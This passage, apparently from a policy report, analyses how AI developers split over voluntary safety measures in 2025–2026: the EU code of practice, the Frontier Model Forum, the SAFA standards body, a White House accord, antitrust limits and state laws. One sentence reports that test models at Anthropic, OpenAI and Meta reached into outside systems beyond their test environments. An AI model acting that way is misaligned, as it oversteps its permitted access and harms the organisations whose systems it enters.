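Only the Seoul commitments cover all eight American companies in the table. One likely reason is that each company writes its own framework and decides which risks are intolerable, so a developer could sign without accepting a rule written by a competitor or a regulator. In the six-firm pledge described earlier, less burdensome adoption made cooperation easier. Signing the Seoul commitments also required little of companies, though keeping them could still be expensive.

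Some missing signatures are little or no evidence of opposition. xAI announced its existence only nine days before the July 2023 ceremony, and Chinese developers were never likely candidates for an agreement with a US president. DeepSeek and Alibaba signed none of these six instruments, but they were among 17 companies that made separate safety commitments through a Chinese industry alliance in December 2024.

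### Three answers to the EU code

The EU code of practice shows most clearly which developers signed in full, signed in part or refused, because they all responded to the same text at about the same time.

The law behind the code is the EU's AI Act, which applies to any company that provides a general-purpose AI model in the EU. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) sets out the main duties. Every provider must document certain information for regulators and companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train the model. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and chemical incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

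The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with these duties. Independent experts wrote its three chapters, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters apply to all providers, while the safety and security chapter applies only to the few with the most advanced models. A developer that refuses to sign the code must still meet the duties, whereas a chemical firm could avoid Responsible Care's requirements by not joining.

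By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole code. OpenAI considered the code a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in the region, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Anthropic said the code advanced transparency, safety and accountability. Google signed but warned that parts of the AI Act could have unintended consequences, as The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had said beforehand that the company would probably sign.

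The French developer Mistral also signed, although it had recently joined other European companies in asking the EU to delay the Act by two years. Google and Mistral had both criticised the law that the code implements, so signing is a poor guide to whether a company likes the rules.

Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He objected that the code created legal uncertainties for developers and that some of its measures went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also shared European companies' complaints about the Act, and said overreach would slow the development of frontier models in Europe and hold back businesses that wanted to build on them.

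This public opposition makes Meta a dissenting outsider with respect to the code, not a free rider.

Kaplan's first objection is the opposite of the Commission's argument that signing gives companies more legal certainty, though both could be partly right. A signatory knows which document the Commission will judge it by, but it also commits to wording that no court has interpreted. The second objection is difficult to assess because Kaplan didn't name the measures he had in mind. If he was right, though, a company could avoid those obligations only by refusing the code.

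xAI chose partial membership. Two weeks after Meta's refusal, it announced that it would sign the safety and security chapter. Shah (2025), in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, quotes its statement that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and that the copyright provisions were an overreach.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains what each choice involves:

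| | Full signatories | xAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and security duties | Show compliance by following the code | Shows compliance by following the code | Must show compliance another way |
| Transparency and copyright duties | Show compliance by following the code | Must show compliance another way | Must show compliance another way |
| What the Commission mainly checks | Whether they follow the code | Whether it follows the safety chapter, and its own evidence on the rest | Its own evidence |

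Signing has other benefits. The Commission promised that, at first, it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every measure as acting in good faith. Signatories also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the Commission's AI Office, that discusses how to apply the code. These are selective benefits, but they come from a regulator rather than an association.

A company that doesn't sign has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a "gap analysis" that compares those measures with the ones in the code. Meta may therefore have to compare its measures with the code it refused to sign, although it can still argue that the Act requires less. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, because the AI Office knows less about how the company works.

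The Commission divides these benefits by chapter, so a company that opts out of one chapter loses that chapter's benefits and keeps the others. This gives full signatories a reason not to drop a chapter. As of September 2026, xAI was the only company listed as a partial signatory.

Bargaining-free membership in Germany proved much more popular than signing part of the code. But it frees a firm from the agreed wages, whereas xAI, which signed only part of the code, still has legal duties on copyright and transparency. The code is more like the German construction industry, where firms gain little by opting out. However, one partial signatory is not much evidence, and companies can withdraw from the code at any time. If the Commission updates the code, signatories will be invited to sign the new version and can reconsider then.

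Refusing to sign carried little risk for the first year, because the duties on model providers began to apply in August 2025 but the AI Office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Signing has not spared companies from scrutiny. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about safety incidents. The incidents would probably have prompted questions even if the companies had not signed. A better way to test the value of signing would be to compare how many routine requests the AI Office sends to signatories and to Meta.

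### What members of the Frontier Model Forum get

No regulator rewards companies for joining the Frontier Model Forum, so the Forum has to offer them a benefit itself. Besides paying, members must show that their safety reviews can delay or suspend a model's release, according to the Forum. They must also support safety research, including third-party evaluations, and take part in the Forum's workshops. Companies that already do these things can easily meet the conditions, which should deter companies that don't want to do them.

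The Forum's most valuable known benefit is information sharing about adversarial distillation, which has little to do with safety standards. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reported in April 2026 that the three companies were using the Forum for this purpose. In distillation, a developer trains one model on a large number of answers from another, which can reproduce many of the original model's abilities for much less than the original cost to build. Distillation is adversarial when the developer does it without permission and against the terms of service of the company that built the original model.

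US officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs American AI companies billions of dollars a year in profit, according to a person familiar with their findings. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of unauthorised distillation.

Sharing information helps because a copier can spread its requests across many accounts and several companies. Activity that seems harmless to one company may look organised when three compare their records. Cybersecurity firms exchange information about attackers for the same reason.

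This is a selective benefit, and it may leave outsiders worse off rather than letting them free ride on the Forum's work. If the three companies make their own models harder to copy, a copier may turn to a developer that gets no warnings, such as xAI.

In a memo to Congress, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the capabilities of American developers. OpenAI used the term in a different sense, because DeepSeek would benefit if the Forum's information sharing failed.

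This service is less useful to a member whose model anybody can download, because that company has much less to protect from copying. Of the Forum's six members, the report named only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed that it took part, while the other two and the Forum declined to comment. If Amazon, Meta and Microsoft don't take part, they must have other reasons for belonging to the Forum.

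Competition law also limits what the companies can share. People familiar with the arrangement said the companies were unsure what antitrust guidance allowed and wanted the government to clarify it. Their caution is understandable, because Hoberg and Neretina found evidence that competitors who meet in associations sometimes divide up markets.

President Trump's 2025 AI Action Plan proposed a centre for sharing and analysing information, partly to deal with distillation. If the government opened such a centre to every American developer, the Forum could lose much of its advantage, because developers could get similar information without being members.

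Companies can value the Forum for its warnings about copying without agreeing on anything else. Meta was still a member in December 2025, five months after it refused to sign the EU code, and was represented there by its director of AI policy and governance.

### Zuckerberg's case against coordination

In September 2026, the debate shifted from safety standards to the pace of AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and xAI's Elon Musk supported Amodei's call for companies to "pace the frontier", according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's call.

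Zuckerberg answered in his post of 15 September and in an interview with the journalist Joanna Stern three days later. He told Stern (2026), in *Exclusive Mark Zuckerberg interview*, that he didn't think companies needed "some kind of industrywide coordination to not necessarily mess this up", and that each company should instead take whatever time it needs when it finds a problem.

Reuters, which attributed the interview to NBC News, left out the end of that sentence. In the full sentence, Zuckerberg denied only that coordination is necessary to avoid a bad outcome.

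In a post quoted in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Zuckerberg argued that developers have good reason to make AI agents that do what people ask, because people won't want agents that don't. Legal liability adds to the pressure. The Associated Press reported that he also thought companies should use most of their computing power to serve people instead of racing to build AI that can improve itself.

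These incentives should work best when a fault harms the customer and the customer notices. An agent that books the wrong flight will lose users quickly. The incentives work less well when the harm falls on somebody else or happens during testing, before a model has customers who could stop buying it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems from test environments. OpenAI and Meta have also disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their tests.

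Liability could fill part of this gap. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over one such incident. But a company expects to pay only for harm that a court would trace to it, and only as much as it could afford. In Gan's model, even the prospect of losing everything doesn't slow developers down enough.

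Meta's delay of its Muse agent shows that a company will sometimes wait without asking its rivals to do the same. Zuckerberg presented the delay as right for both Meta and the public, which suggests it was also good business. The delay is weaker evidence of what Meta would do if waiting meant permanently losing customers to a close competitor.

Zuckerberg signed the White House accord on 29 September, eleven days after the interview. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’*, cites reports that Zuckerberg had pitched the idea at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted the text.

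Signing the accord largely fits Zuckerberg's view that each company should look after its own models, because each signatory sets up its own controls and audits and none has to match another's pace. But the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, a modest form of the industry-wide coordination he had called unnecessary.

Writing the first draft also gives a company influence over what an agreement leaves out. Zuckerberg may have helped produce a weaker agreement than Amodei wanted, as a dissenting firm might by joining an association's committee. He may equally have written down what he thought all the companies would accept.

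### Stated reasons and commercial positions

Companies usually give reasons that suit their business, so it is hard to tell whether they sincerely believe them. Choices that put a company at a disadvantage are better evidence of its beliefs, but the table has few clear examples.

When Meta refused to sign the EU code, its main models, the Llama series, had open weights, meaning that anybody could download and run them. A developer can't withdraw such a model after release or easily see how people use it, so duties that last for the model's lifetime are harder to meet. This gives Meta a plausible commercial motive for refusing, though Kaplan didn't include it in his stated reasons. Mistral also releases models with open weights, and it signed all three chapters, so open weights alone don't force a company to refuse. They could still have influenced Meta's decision, because Mistral, as a European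 company, may depend more on the Commission's goodwill.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the three companies planning SAFA, have the strongest public models. Their leaders also supported a coordinated pace. A slowdown would protect their lead and reduce the chance of a company behind them, such as Meta, catching up, so each side has a commercial reason for its position.

Musk is a partial exception, because he supported Amodei's call even though xAI is also behind the leaders. A more charitable explanation of the same facts is that the companies with the most capable models worry more because they see dangerous behaviour first. Public statements can't settle which explanation is right, but the leaders' behaviour might if a competitor catches up.

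Supporting the call committed Musk to little, since he didn't have to slow down unless the others agreed to. xAI's signatures fit its stated position fairly well. It accepted the Seoul commitments, the EU's safety chapter and the accord, and rejected the chapters it said had little to do with safety. But its objection to the copyright chapter doesn't explain why it differed from OpenAI or Google, which also train models on large amounts of other people's work. The objection also doesn't explain why xAI is outside the Frontier Model Forum. xAI may never have applied, or it may not have met the criteria.

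**Chip sales.** Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, took a position close to Zuckerberg's, arguing that companies should pause if they find a product unsafe but should otherwise "run as fast as they can". Nvidia sells chips to most of the companies that would slow down, so a slowdown would reduce its sales even if its own models were unaffected. Signatories to the accord agree to controls on models but not to a slower pace, so signing is a small burden for a company that earns most of its money from hardware. Nvidia's interest in chip sales explains Huang's opposition to a slowdown but not the company's absence from the EU list, because signing the code wouldn't reduce demand for chips.

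Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole EU code but not the accord, the reverse of what Meta did. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among those who attended the White House meeting without signing.

They could be free riders. If the accord persuades the president that no new law is necessary, both companies benefit without promising him anything. But they had already accepted the EU's safety chapter, so they were probably not trying to avoid safety obligations in general. They also can't easily argue that the accord was meant for other companies, since both belong to a forum that admits only firms able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale.

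Amazon's case may have a more ordinary explanation. Bezos no longer runs the company day to day and may not have been there to commit it to anything. This explanation wouldn't apply to Nadella.

The motives of the Chinese developers are the hardest to infer. Most of them release models with open weights and compete on price, so a common slowdown led by American companies would give them a chance to catch up. Politics could keep them out even if they wanted to join, and companies that share warnings about DeepSeek and Moonshot are unlikely to invite them into the same forum. MiniMax did accept the Seoul commitments, and Anthropic later accused it of copying. The alleged copying wouldn't breach those commitments, which concern severe risks from a company's own models. The AI Act still applies to a Chinese developer that stays off the EU list if it offers a general-purpose model in Europe.

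## What divided AI developers obtained from governments

In July 2026, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis proposed a standards body for frontier AI that the US government would oversee. OpenAI and Anthropic joined Google in working on the idea, but by late September the three companies were planning to set up the body, SAFA, without the government. In the meantime, the heads of Meta and Nvidia had objected to new regulation. This split may have kept the three companies from getting federal backing, though President Trump had other reasons to withhold it.

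### The order Trump dropped in May

Trump had already abandoned one plan for reviewing new models. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump* reported that Trump called off the signing of an executive order on 21 May, hours after the White House had sent invitations and while some executives were already travelling to Washington. Under the order, developers would have voluntarily shown the government their most advanced models up to 90 days before release, so that agencies could look for dangerous capabilities and prepare defences.

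Developers disagreed about Trump's AI order. Semafor's *Musk, Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reported that OpenAI supported it, while Musk, Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, persuaded the White House to call it off. Musk denied this and said Trump spoke to him only after declining to sign. The Straits Times' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* reported that Meta said the same about Zuckerberg. Sacks's role is less disputed.

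Sacks argued that companies would feel they had to wait for government clearance even though the system was voluntary, and that a later president could make it compulsory. Officials replied that Trump's order wouldn't bind a later president. Their reply doesn't fully answer Sacks, since a later president could more easily make an existing review compulsory than create one.

After Trump issued another order in June, officials discussed voluntary release standards with developers, according to Stan's *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (2026). Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* reported that by September, developers could submit a model for government review up to 30 days before release. That was a third of the period in the May draft, but more than twice the 14 days that technology companies had reportedly asked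 for. The objections in May may have led to the shorter period.

Constantin (2026), in *Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run*, sees a pattern in which binding plans become voluntary after companies contact the administration. The May order doesn't quite fit this pattern because it was voluntary from the start. Trump dropped it anyway, which suggests that even a voluntary plan could worry him.

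### How the three companies lost federal oversight

Hassabis's plan was more ambitious than the May order. He wanted a permanent body, modelled on FINRA, to test advanced models before release. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would staff it, industry would pay for it and the government would oversee it. It would also work with government agencies and national laboratories on tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological threats, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026).

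The plan seemed to have a good chance at first. Fortune (2026) called it politically astute because the administration had repeatedly rejected a licensing system, and Hassabis was offering one that would start out voluntary and cost taxpayers little. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was considering a similar agency that would report to the SEC. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* predicted that the industry and the administration could soon converge on such a regulator.

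AI developers remained divided over the proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog. In mid-August, senior White House officials presented the plan to Trump and, separately, to companies including Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump called Zuckerberg in the week of 17 August. Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog in private call* gives two accounts of what Zuckerberg told him. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the regulator. Another person briefed on the call said that he hadn't asked Trump to change course, but had urged him to appoint people who shared the president's light-touch approach.

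In the first account, Zuckerberg was an outsider trying to stop the body. In the second, he thought it might go ahead and wanted to make it less demanding, as a reluctant firm might join an association to influence its rules.

The administration had meanwhile circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for the most advanced developers. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that the order had stalled, but officials were still reviewing the idea in early September. According to Constantin, the two remaining options were a FINRA-style body, funded by the firms it would oversee, and a voluntary ratings scheme like the Motion Picture Association's for films.

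Officials had also begun to complain that the developers disagreed. House Speaker Mike Johnson told CNN in mid-September that the developers had no consensus and should meet at once to work out standards with the government. The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find industry consensus before it would get involved, and the three companies went ahead alone.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA would take over some of the work that Hassabis had wanted a government-backed body to do. Asianet Newsable lists four planned functions:

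- supporting outside organisations that test models before release
- setting guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents
- defining what developers' voluntary commitments require in practice
- setting qualifications for independent auditors

The third function could be the most useful if companies accept SAFA's definitions. Two developers may promise to test for dangerous capabilities, but one might spend a day on it and the other a month. A common definition would let outsiders judge whether each had kept its promise.

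The three companies hadn't decided whether SAFA should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some testing. Some members of the working group thought CAISI lacked the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and wanted SAFA to run more evaluations. That would give SAFA direct knowledge of the models, but it would be evaluating the companies that fund it.

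| | Hassabis's proposal in July | SAFA as planned in September |
|---|---|---|
| Government role | Oversight | None at first, though some company representatives hoped for a relationship later |
| Funding | Mostly industry | The developers |
| Testing before release | By the body itself | By outside organisations, and perhaps also by SAFA |
| Participation | Voluntary at first | Membership undecided |
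| Enforcement | Possible government backing | Not set out |

SAFA's lack of defined enforcement powers matters more than it would for most trade associations because its planners based it on FINRA. Unlike a broker that FINRA expels, a developer that left SAFA could keep selling its models.

It is also uncertain which developers SAFA would cover. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese-language account of The Information's reporting, 李 writes that the planners didn't expect to include Meta or many open-source developers in the first round of evaluations. SAFA would write the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation, so it could cover those developers later if their models became capable enough.

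Leaving Meta out at first would make SAFA easier to launch, because the founders wouldn't need its agreement, but SAFA would have no influence over one of the companies most opposed to coordination. If Meta's models later met the benchmarks, SAFA would be asking Meta to follow rules that three competitors had written, and Meta would have no obligation to agree.

The planners seem to have wanted leaders both parties would trust. For chief executive, they considered Sriram Krishnan, who advised Trump on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, who directed President Biden's science policy office. Former Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice was on the shortlist for chair. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reported that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar but hadn't contacted everyone on their lists.

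SAFA appears not to have launched by early December 2026. The Information had reported that the companies were aiming for the end of the year or early 2027. On 12 October, Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, described them as still building it. Some headlines described SAFA as if it already existed, which may explain why accounts of its status differ.

By then, the government was working through the White House accord instead. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that officials met all six signatories on 3 December and agreed dates for several steps. Each company was to hire an external auditor by 31 December, so the three companies planning SAFA will probably choose auditors before SAFA has decided what qualifications an auditor needs.

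### Whether division cost them the order

The timing fits the claim that division stopped the executive order. Officials presented the plan, Trump heard Zuckerberg's objections within days, and the order stalled. According to 李, it stalled because Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly opposed it. Officials also said they were waiting because there was no consensus.

But Stan gives a different reason, that the draft didn't win enough support inside the administration. Both could be true if the two executives' objections strengthened the position of officials who already disliked the plan. In Semafor's similar account of the May order, executives appealed to officials on the National Economic Council and in the vice-president's office who wanted faster AI development.

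Trump's own opposition to regulation is the most serious rival explanation. He said he had dropped the May order because it might have been a "blocker". In September, he dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", according to The Straits Times, and threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow AI development. He might have rejected a regulator even if every developer had asked for one.

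But Trump didn't reject every measure. He issued the June order and signed the accord, and his own officials had drafted the order for a self-regulatory organisation. He seems to have objected to anything that might delay new models. Hassabis's proposed body would have tested models before release, so it was vulnerable to that objection even if only a few developers raised it.

**Competition with China** is harder to separate from the developers' division, because opponents of the plan used it as an argument. In an August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that delaying a model's release by even a month would add significant risk to American leadership. Sacks had made a similar argument in May. If the developers had agreed with each other, fewer of them would have told Trump that testing would help China. But many officials already worried about China, so Trump would probably have heard the argument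 anyway.

The midterm elections in November may also have discouraged action. 李 reports that Congress was making slow progress before the elections and that the White House wasn't actively pursuing new AI rules. Fortune (2026) pointed out in May that regulation divided Trump's supporters, who included technology investors who wanted less of it. Any decision could therefore have annoyed part of his base shortly before the vote.

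Elections don't always favour delay, though. Austin cites polls in which 57 per cent of Americans wanted immediate federal regulation of AI and 86 per cent supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development. A president worried mainly about voters might have seen a testing body as popular. If the elections were the main obstacle, the administration would probably have returned to the plan afterwards. It hadn't publicly done so by early December, but a month is too short to tell whether the elections were the main obstacle.

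Officials who didn't want to regulate may also have used the demand for consensus as an excuse, knowing that competitors probably wouldn't agree. The developers could test this by agreeing and then asking for the same thing again.

The accord is a partial test. Stan's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026) reports that the idea came from Zuckerberg's conversation with Johnson at the state dinner. Johnson had complained about the lack of consensus. Huang helped gather support from other executives, and Zuckerberg told reporters that the whole industry could agree to the accord. Trump signed it the week after the dinner.

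When developers brought the president an accord they agreed on, he accepted it quickly. But it has no penalties and created no regulator, so it was much easier to accept than the order. His acceptance shows that the administration valued agreement among developers, but not that agreement would have been enough to get federal oversight.

The May order is another reason for doubt. Its drafters had taken substantial advice from the industry, but Sacks, then an investor and not a developer, still helped persuade Trump to drop it. He would have objected even if all the developers had agreed with one another.

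Division within the industry probably contributed to the loss of the order by giving a reluctant president an easy reason to wait. Truijens and Hanegraaff gave a slightly different explanation for Europe, where disagreement can leave officials unsure what an industry wants. Trump had a clear preference, and the split meant part of the industry would support him whatever he decided. The split might have mattered much less to a president who wanted to regulate.

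Dissent also took very little effort, as it did for firm F in the earlier example. Zuckerberg only had to take a phone call from Trump, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had to help design an institution. Antena 3's *Mark Zuckerberg a avut o discuție secretă cu Donald Trump, sfârșită prost*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting, notes that any White House plan for AI was vulnerable to private objections made directly to Trump.

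The divided developers kept their access to government. Hassabis briefed White House officials, and the leaders of all three companies could still reach the administration. But the companies lost the government's willingness to trust an industry body with public authority. This fits the expectation that a split harms an industry's attempt to regulate itself more than its ability to get meetings.

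### How competition law limits coordination

US antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. According to Austin, for weeks before the accord the leading developers had called this law the biggest obstacle to coordinating on safety. They and their supporters suggested an exemption, a "safe harbour" for specified activities, or official guidance on what the law already allows.

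Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq. He meant that leading developers might use safety rules to keep competitors out and the exemption to protect the arrangement from legal challenge.

Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more encouraging but also saw no need for an exemption, because he thought existing law could accommodate safety work. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance. Two officials from the previous administration largely agreed with them. Jonathan Kanter, who previously held Woodward's post, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security, and the former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that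 AI companies have no exemption from existing laws.

Governments' replies depend on what the developers want to agree on. If two companies tell each other about a kind of request that makes their models reveal private data, both can fix the fault, and they still have as much reason to compete on price and quality. If they instead agree not to release new models before March, customers have to wait, and each company knows that it won't lose business to the other by waiting. Whatever its purpose, that agreement resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output.

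The FTC and the Justice Department made a similar distinction in a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity. They said that sharing technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to stop it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if companies designed the exchange properly. Such information differs from information about prices, output, customers or business plans. The Frontier Model Forum's warnings about unauthorised copying are closer to this kind of sharing than Amodei's proposed slowdown is.

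Mondaq considers agreements on model capabilities, training investment, release timing and the pace of innovation closer to the limits of antitrust law. A company can slow down alone without an antitrust problem, which is one practical advantage of Zuckerberg's preference for individual action. A safety reason could help defend a joint slowdown in court, but wouldn't automatically make the agreement lawful.

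Much of SAFA's planned work, including incident reports and qualifications for auditors, should be on the safer side of this distinction. Testing before release is less clear. If SAFA only published a method, each developer could still decide separately what to do with the results. But if every member promised not to release a model until it passed, a slow or demanding test would also restrict what they could sell.

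Official guidance would reduce the risk. The agencies can say when they don't intend to sue, and the Justice Department can review a specific plan in advance. But a state attorney general or a private company could still bring a case. Only Congress could provide a full exemption, and the agencies have shown little enthusiasm for one.

Division makes this risk worse because a developer outside SAFA would have a reason to complain if members' standards made its models harder to sell. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. If every major developer joined SAFA, there would be fewer likely complainants and a safety agreement would be more effective. But an agreement on pace would then cover nearly the whole market and leave customers with fewer alternatives, which could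 make it more suspect.

Under the accord, the signatories have federal approval to meet regularly and develop safety standards. Austin describes this as something like a soft antitrust waiver, but also as a possible threat, because the administration can choose which coordination to approve and which to prosecute. Ferguson attended the signing, and the next morning he revealed that the FTC was investigating several signatories over possible harm to consumers. The investigation gives the companies another reason to avoid displeasing the administration, though it isn't an antitrust case.

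### State laws and rival political spending

The developers' disagreement also affected the dispute over state AI laws. Many technology companies prefer one national rule to different rules in each state, and some want that national rule to be weaker. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year limit on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Anthropic's Amodei had publicly opposed the limit, which other technology companies supported.

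One developer's dissent can't explain such a large majority, since state officials from both parties also wanted to keep their powers. But Amodei's opposition made it harder for supporters of the limit to claim that frontier developers couldn't work under state laws.

States have since gone further than the federal government. Tam, in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, describes four laws with different duties:

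| State | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| California | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents | From January 2026 |
| New York | Safety duties under the RAISE Act | From January 2027 |
| Illinois | Annual independent audits of compliance | From 2028 |
| Connecticut | Internal channels for reporting risks, and protection for whistleblowers | Narrower than the other laws |

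OpenAI took an intermediate position in 2026. In May it was pressing for state regulation, reportedly with White House approval, even though Trump had issued an order threatening states that passed unwelcome AI laws. Dealing with a few states may have been OpenAI's best way to influence rules while the federal government was divided. A developer can also accept a state law in the hope that other states will copy it and create something close to a national standard.

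Before the November 2026 elections, people and companies in the industry funded opposing political groups. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed Leading the Future, which favours a national framework over separate state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stronger AI safeguards. Brockman's donations were personal and don't necessarily represent OpenAI's position, but they show that a company can support regulation in one place while one of its leaders funds opposition to similar rules elsewhere.

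The laws that remain in force are a more useful measure of what the money achieved than wins and losses in these elections. Political groups often support candidates who would have won anyway, and few people vote on AI policy alone. In late November, Tam described states as moving ahead while bipartisan proposals in Congress for audits, incident reports and testing before release had yet to become law.

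The companies that wanted to override state laws and those that wanted a federal safety body both needed the federal government to act, so both were disappointed when it didn't. Opponents of the May order and supporters of state laws could benefit from inaction. This resembles the Chamber of Commerce's experience with the climate bill, when defending existing policy required less support than changing it. The developers' disagreement may not have caused the inaction, since Congress was divided for many other reasons.

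### Companies that use AI

In November 2026, seven companies that use AI launched a separate association, the AI Deployer Council. Such companies share some interests with developers. For instance, a bank that uses an AI model in every state might welcome a single national law as much as the model's developer would.

But the bank and the developer could disagree about who pays when the model gives a customer harmful advice, and the bank would want to know about faults the developer might prefer to keep private. The new council lets officials hear from companies like the bank without going through the developers, so it could either support the developers or become another source of disagreement.

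These customers may not support the developers, given Pagliari and Young's finding about telecommunications companies. The Deployer Council is still too new to show whether AI will be different.

### Whether division protects the public

Critics of the leading developers don't think a united industry is desirable. They worry about capture, in which companies gain so much influence over their regulator that it serves them instead of the public. They see disagreement among developers as useful because each can expose the others' self-interest.

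Gomez agreed that AI needs guardrails, but objected to the largest American companies deciding who writes them. Zuckerberg made a related argument, that it was a mistake to treat an extreme concentration of power as the only safe way to develop AI (Griffin and Wagner, 2026, *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI*). 李 reports that some people in the industry also worried that SAFA would become a barrier to competitors, especially open-source developers.

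A common standard can favour large companies even if the people who wrote it meant well. Suppose an evaluation costs $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in yearly revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it, while a start-up with $10 million would spend half. SAFA could reduce this problem by evaluating only the most capable models, which few start-ups can afford to train. But it would have to let smaller companies influence the threshold, because their models could soon exceed one that looks high now.

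The FINRA model raises the same worry. Fortune cites Senator Elizabeth Warren's repeated criticism of FINRA as evidence that self-regulatory bodies can at least appear to have conflicts of interest. The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) mentions the criticism that such bodies are private and unaccountable but exercise powers that belong to government. The article still supports the model for frontier AI, because AI develops faster than federal agencies usually write rules.

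Division prevented Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from getting an official role for a body they would fund. If that body would have been too lenient or kept competitors out, the public benefited from this. But Hassabis had proposed government oversight partly to limit those dangers. The three companies then planned SAFA without that oversight, so they could end up with more control over the rules but less power to apply them to anyone else.

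The split also left decisions with large companies. Zuckerberg, who runs one of the largest, became the accord's main author. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a step toward self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves some questions unanswered. People who share his preference for voluntary rules could regard the developers' disagreement as productive, but supporters of compulsory testing would see the accord as a poor substitute.

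Austin's objection applies to both the accord and SAFA, because executives and officials negotiated them in private. Competition between the companies gave the public some information about their motives, but it didn't give the public a vote or a place in the meetings, or produce the independent standards that most Americans said they wanted. Disagreement among companies is more likely to protect the public when officials also listen to people outside the industry and have the authority to make a rule that none of the companies wrote.

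## Whether AI developers have kept their voluntary commitments

The White House accord and SAFA both rely on developers to keep promises that no law enforces. The fullest record of how well developers keep such promises comes from the commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023, because researchers have scored each company on them.

### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

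*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) grades the 15 companies that signed in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. It splits the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the wording of the pledge. One commitment was to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The paper splits this commitment into three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which employees have access.

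A company earned a point if its public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed about 76 per cent of the time. The whole team then settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI did best with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple did worst with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Scores varied even more between subjects than between companies:

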